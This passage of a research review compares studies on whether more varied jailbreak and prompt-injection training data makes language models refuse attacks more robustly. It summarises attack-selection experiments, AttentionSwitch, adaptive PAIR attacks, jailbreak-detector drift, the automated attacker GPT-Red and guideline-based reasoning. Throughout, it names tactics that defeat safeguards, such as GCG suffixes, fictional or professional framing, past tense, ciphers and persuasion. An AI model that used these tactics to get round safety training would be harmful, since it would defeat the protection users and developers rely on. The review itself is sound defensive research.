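*Characterizing Model-Native Skills* held the number of attacks fixed and changed how they were chosen. The researchers collected 1,494 jailbreak prompts from 32 papers, each on a different family of attack. They ran every prompt through Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, a model with weak safety training, and recorded the last token's hidden state in a middle layer. They compressed each hidden state to 25 numbers, which kept 73% of the variation. An algorithm then picked attacks one at a time, always taking the one farthest from its nearest neighbour among those already picked.

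The method can therefore skip an attack that reads differently from the others but has nearly the same effect inside the model. The researchers argue that such redundancy is common, because attacks from different families overlapped heavily in a two-dimensional plot of the hidden states. But reducing 25 dimensions to two can create overlap that wasn't there, so the plot overstates how similar the families are.

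The researchers fine-tuned the model on 50 to 100 attacks, along with a fixed set of harmless instructions. They then counted how many attacks it explicitly refused on two tests of 2,000 attacks each. One test was WildJailbreak, and the other combined known tactics in new ways.

| Training attacks | WildJailbreak, selected | WildJailbreak, random | Combined tactics, selected | Combined tactics, random |
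|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 141 | 125 | 174 | 169 |
| 60 | 388 | 376 | 382 | 363 |
| 70 | 402 | 379 | 540 | 515 |
| 80 | 437 | 402 | 690 | 660 |
| 90 | 452 | 437 | 824 | 795 |
| 100 | 498 | 461 | 940 | 905 |

Training on selected attacks produced more refusals than training on random ones in all 12 comparisons, but the difference was never more than 37 refusals in 2,000, or 1.9 percentage points. Any one of these differences could plausibly be due to chance. On WildJailbreak, 70 selected attacks did exactly as well as 80 random ones, and 80 selected attacks did as well as 90 random ones, so selection helped about as much as adding ten random attacks. On the other test, it helped as much as adding two or three. The paper describes the gains as largest with the fewest attacks, but measured in refusals, they were largest with 100 attacks.

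Variety could still matter despite these small gains, because the random samples were already varied. If the 32 families were the same size, 50 random attacks would cover about 25 of them. The study didn't test a sample that resembles a concentrated dataset, such as 50 attacks from two or three families. Its main results also count only refusals of attacks, so a model that had started refusing more requests of every kind would have scored better too.

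### Fifteen attacks of one kind or of three

*AttentionSwitch* (Obidov, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared narrow and mixed training sets of equal size. Without changing the model's weights, its method learns to strengthen or weaken the output of a fifth of the model's attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. Training used 15 harmful prompts and 15 harmless ones.

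The mixed version's 15 harmful prompts were five direct requests, five human-written jailbreaks, and five prompts from GCG, an automated method that appends a string of characters chosen to make the model comply. In each narrow version, all 15 were of one kind. The researchers applied each version to five models with 7 to 27 billion parameters and tested them on nine types of attack, using 235 prompts of each type. The training data never included PAIR, the automated rewriting method. The figures below are averages over the five models.

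| Harmful training prompts | Rejected, all nine types | Rejected, human-written jailbreaks | Rejected, PAIR | Harmless look-alikes refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2% | 57.2% | 48.9% | 8.6% |
| Five of each kind | 96.6% | 88.7% | 92.3% | 10.1% |
| 15 direct requests | 96.4% | 94.4% | 93.8% | 10.3% |
| 15 human-written jailbreaks | 98.3% | 98.9% | 98.5% | 11.1% |
| 15 GCG attacks | 97.2% | 93.7% | 92.3% | 11.4% |

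A wider range of training attacks didn't help here. Training on fifteen direct requests protected the models against human-written jailbreaks better than training on the mixed set, even though the mixed set included some jailbreaks of that kind. The best training set was also narrow, with only human-written jailbreaks. If that result holds up, the kind of attack in the data matters more than the number of kinds.

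In WildJailbreak, training on direct requests had a very different result, leaving an attack success rate (ASR) of 57.5% on disguised ones. The models' starting points probably explain much of the difference. Obidov and colleagues began with chat models that already rejected 71% of the attacks, and trained each model on its own earlier refusals. Fifteen examples can't teach a model much about harm, but they can apparently extend its existing refusals to more attacks. The WildJailbreak models had to learn to refuse from the training data. A developer training a model that already refuses well may therefore gain less from varied attacks than one starting from scratch.

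The test set was also less varied than it sounds, because six of its nine attack types use the same tactic, an automated search for strings of text that defeat the model. If those six are counted as one type, the effective number of types is about 2.1. Some of the searches barely worked even on the original Llama 3.1, which rejected 94.5% of direct requests and 95.3% of requests with strings from one search method.

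A model can reject most attacks and still be useless because it also rejects most harmless requests. Obidov and colleagues applied standard fine-tuning to the same 30 mixed prompts, and the resulting models rejected 96.1% of attacks, almost the same as with their own method, AttentionSwitch. But those models answered only 24.6% of ordinary harmless requests, compared with 97.7% for AttentionSwitch.

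### Attackers who respond to the defence

In those tests, the attacks stayed fixed while the defence changed. Obidov and colleagues also ran PAIR against the defended models, so the attacking model could adjust its prompts in response to their replies. With training on 15 direct requests, average rejection of PAIR attacks was 93.8% for the fixed prompts but 81.5% for the adaptive ones, so about three times as many adaptive attacks got through. For Llama 3.1, the defence raised rejection of the fixed attacks by 27 points, from 71.5% to 98.3%. Rejection of adaptive attacks reached only 78.3%, a gain of 7 points.

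A defence can also become less effective against attackers who know nothing about it, because attacks change over time. To test this, Piet and colleagues collected 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 harmless ones from February to December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month of data and did not update it. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months.

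The decline is fairly slow, partly because of how the jailbreaks were sampled. For each day, the researchers drew some of them from a website where people voted for their favourites, and popular ones were more likely to be picked. A template that stayed popular could therefore appear in both the first month and the ninth. Holding out whole templates would have been a harder test.

Frequent retraining prevented most of the decline. Each week, the researchers retrained the detector on its own labels for the new prompts. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless prompts, it missed 0.3% of jailbreaks, compared with 4% without retraining. This worked as well as retraining on human labels. Using the detector's own labels works only while attacks change gradually, because a detector that fails to recognise a new kind of attack will label it harmless and then be retrained on that wrong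 label.

For those cases, Piet and colleagues built a second system that judges a prompt by its effect on a model rather than by its wording. It separates a suspicious prompt's template from its request, attaches the template to several other harmful questions, and checks whether a model answers them. This system missed more jailbreaks overall than the retrained detector but caught some automated attacks that the detector had missed. Both systems are separate from the model they protect, so their results don't measure how quickly refusal training goes out of date. The results do suggest that a steady supply of recent attacks can be more useful than one large collection.

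### Can machines supply the variety?

Language models can write attacks far faster than people can, but their attacks also become repetitive. Tava trained an automated attacker in three runs and measured how far apart its attacks on each target behaviour were. By the twelfth round, this spread had fallen by 37% to 39%, while the attacks succeeded more often than at the start. The attacker relied increasingly on hypothetical framing. The size of the decline in spread is a little uncertain, because Tava stopped the experiment once the runs met a set criterion for lost diversity, and the decline was smaller among attacks of similar length.

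Rewarding variety directly may produce only superficial differences. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) trained three attackers that differed only in how training encouraged them to keep their output unpredictable. Two of them almost always presented the request as part of a crime novel or thriller. The third used a much wider range of settings, including documentaries, screenplays, training courses and consultancy work, but its tactic was still to place the harmful request in a respectable fictional or professional setting. The average distance between its attacks was 0.34, compared with 0.30 for the others.

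Training the attacker and the defender together may help. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) reports that its trained attackers wrote more diverse attacks than the model they started from, and that the defender became steadily more robust during training. The attacker can't rely on one kind of attack for long, because the defender learns to resist it.

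OpenAI has used this approach on a much larger scale. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) argue that existing attack datasets are so limited that models quickly overfit to the patterns in them. They trained an attacker, GPT-Red, with about as much computing power as OpenAI uses for the reinforcement learning stage of a production model. In early runs against a single defender, attackers often settled on a narrow class of attacks. When the researchers trained an attacker against nine defenders, it found attacks suited to each, and these didn't always work on the other eight. Training an automated attacker against more varied defenders therefore seems to produce more varied attacks.

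OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, mainly against prompt injection, and held some material back for testing:

- the more successful half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks, after training on the weaker half
- one dataset from each of several areas, such as web search
- everything involving coding agents

During training, the share of attacks the model resisted rose above 50% on every held-out set and reached 89% on the best one. The model also resisted every human-written attack in a replay of the 2025 indirect prompt injection competition, after the researchers corrected one grading error.

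This is the strongest evidence that broad training can protect a model in situations it did not train on. It is weaker evidence about variety itself, because OpenAI increased the number, difficulty and range of attacks together. Smaller controlled runs showed that a trained attacker produced more robust defenders than an untrained one, but either better or more varied attacks could explain that. The competition result also comes from a replay, so no live attackers could adapt to the new model.

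Resisting prompt injection also differs from refusing harmful requests, because the model can often resist by noticing where an instruction comes from, without judging whether it is harmful. Wallace and colleagues say that GPT-Red has had less training on attacks that seek forbidden content, which make up most of the older red-team datasets.

### Teaching reasons instead of adding attacks

Another possibility is that the attacks are varied enough and the replies teach too little. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge*, explain the problem with a result from the theory of how models cope with unfamiliar data:

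error on new attacks ≤ error on training attacks + d + λ

Here d measures how differently the model represents the two sets of attacks internally, and λ is an error that no training can remove. More examples reduce the first term. A wider range of attacks might reduce d, but so might training the model to represent a disguised request the same way as a direct one. The formula gives only an upper limit on the error, so a large d does not guarantee a high error.

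The researchers fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on direct harmful requests paired with refusals, mixed with ordinary helpful examples. The harmful requests came from PKU-SafeRLHF, so some of them probably trace back to Anthropic's crowdworkers. Training on only 800 of them was enough for the model to refuse other direct harmful requests reliably, but it did poorly against requests disguised with shared jailbreak prompts, ciphers, the past tense or persuasion. In the model's internal representations, direct harmful requests were clearly separate from harmless ones, while disguised requests were mixed in with the harmless ones. Increasing the number of harmful requests to 5,000 helped, especially against the past tense and persuasion, even though none of the added requests were disguised.

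They also sampled up to 128 replies to each attack and scored the best one. This reduced the ASR by an average of 60% compared with a single reply, and they conclude that the model already had the knowledge it needed but didn't use it consistently. That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports, because a model that refuses an attack only 2% of the time, perhaps at random, has a 92% chance of refusing at least once in 128 replies.

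Their proposed solution changes only the replies to the harmful requests. A language model receives each request with written guidelines and reasons through it step by step, reflecting on its reasoning and scoring how safe it is. The researchers keep only answers that follow the guidelines and end in a refusal, then train the model to produce the reasoning and refusal without the guidelines in the prompt. They report significantly better results on unfamiliar attacks than with ordinary refusal training. If so, a model can become more robust without being trained on new tactics.

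This is stronger evidence for training on reasons than for training on principles. The guidelines in the experiment mostly covered how to think, for example by taking more steps and checking progress, and included little about what makes a request harmful. Part of the benefit may come from giving the model more time to work out what the user is asking for in a disguised request. OpenAI's deliberative alignment, which Wang, Qin and colleagues cite as related work, also trains models to reason about safety before they answer.

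Written rules can also replace some human attacks by guiding how training examples are generated. Anthropic does this for its Constitutional Classifiers, which check both prompts and replies. Rules can cover a topic that no contributor thought of or wanted to write about. But the model that turns the rules into examples tends to repeat certain phrasings, and Piet and colleagues point out that Anthropic's system doesn't address changes in jailbreaks over time. Reasons and varied attacks are therefore better treated as complements. A fair comparison would need to train on the same requests with and without reasons, then on more varied requests with and without them.

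### Training on some contributors and testing on others

None of these training experiments varied the number of people who wrote the attacks. WildJailbreak is machine-written, and the others sorted attacks by family, date or method. The experiments therefore don't show whether a model trained on attacks by 50 prolific writers learns those writers' habits.

*Stable-GFlowNet* (2026) takes the attacks produced by one automated method, pairs each with a stock refusal to make safety training data, and measures how well training on that data protects a model against attacks from other methods. Repeating this with human contributors in place of the automated methods would provide the missing test of whether training on one contributor's attacks protects a model against attacks from others.

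A researcher could use the contributor numbers in Anthropic's transcripts to divide the contributors into five groups, then train a model to refuse attacks from four of the groups. A second model would train on the same number of attacks, drawn at random from all five groups. Both models would be tested on the fifth group's attacks, excluding any that the second model had trained on. If the second model did better, the difference would show how much it had gained from learning the test authors' habits. The researcher would need to repeat this with different groupings, since the result could depend on which groups contained the few very prolific contributors.

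Both models would also need an over-refusal test that includes harmless requests written in a contributor's template.

A small difference between the two models could mean that both had learned to recognise harm, or only that the contributors all wrote in much the same way. The second explanation is quite possible, given how few tactics GPT-4 found in Anthropic's prompts. Adding attacks from another source, such as jailbreak prompts shared online, would help to distinguish the two explanations.

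Capping each person's share would test a practical remedy. In the earlier worked example, where 50 of 300 people wrote 80% of the attacks, a cap of 100 attacks per person would have these effects:

| | No cap | Cap of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 38,961 | about 12,800 |
| Share from the top 50 | 80% | 39% |
| Effective number of contributors | 77 | about 220 |

The cap nearly triples the effective number of contributors but discards two-thirds of the attacks. The comparison should therefore be between a model trained on the capped set and one trained on about 12,800 attacks drawn at random from the full set, where the top 50 contributors would still supply about 80% of the attacks. If the two models did equally well on attacks by new people, the concentration of contributors would matter little for training, and a developer would have no reason to discard the other 26,000 attacks.
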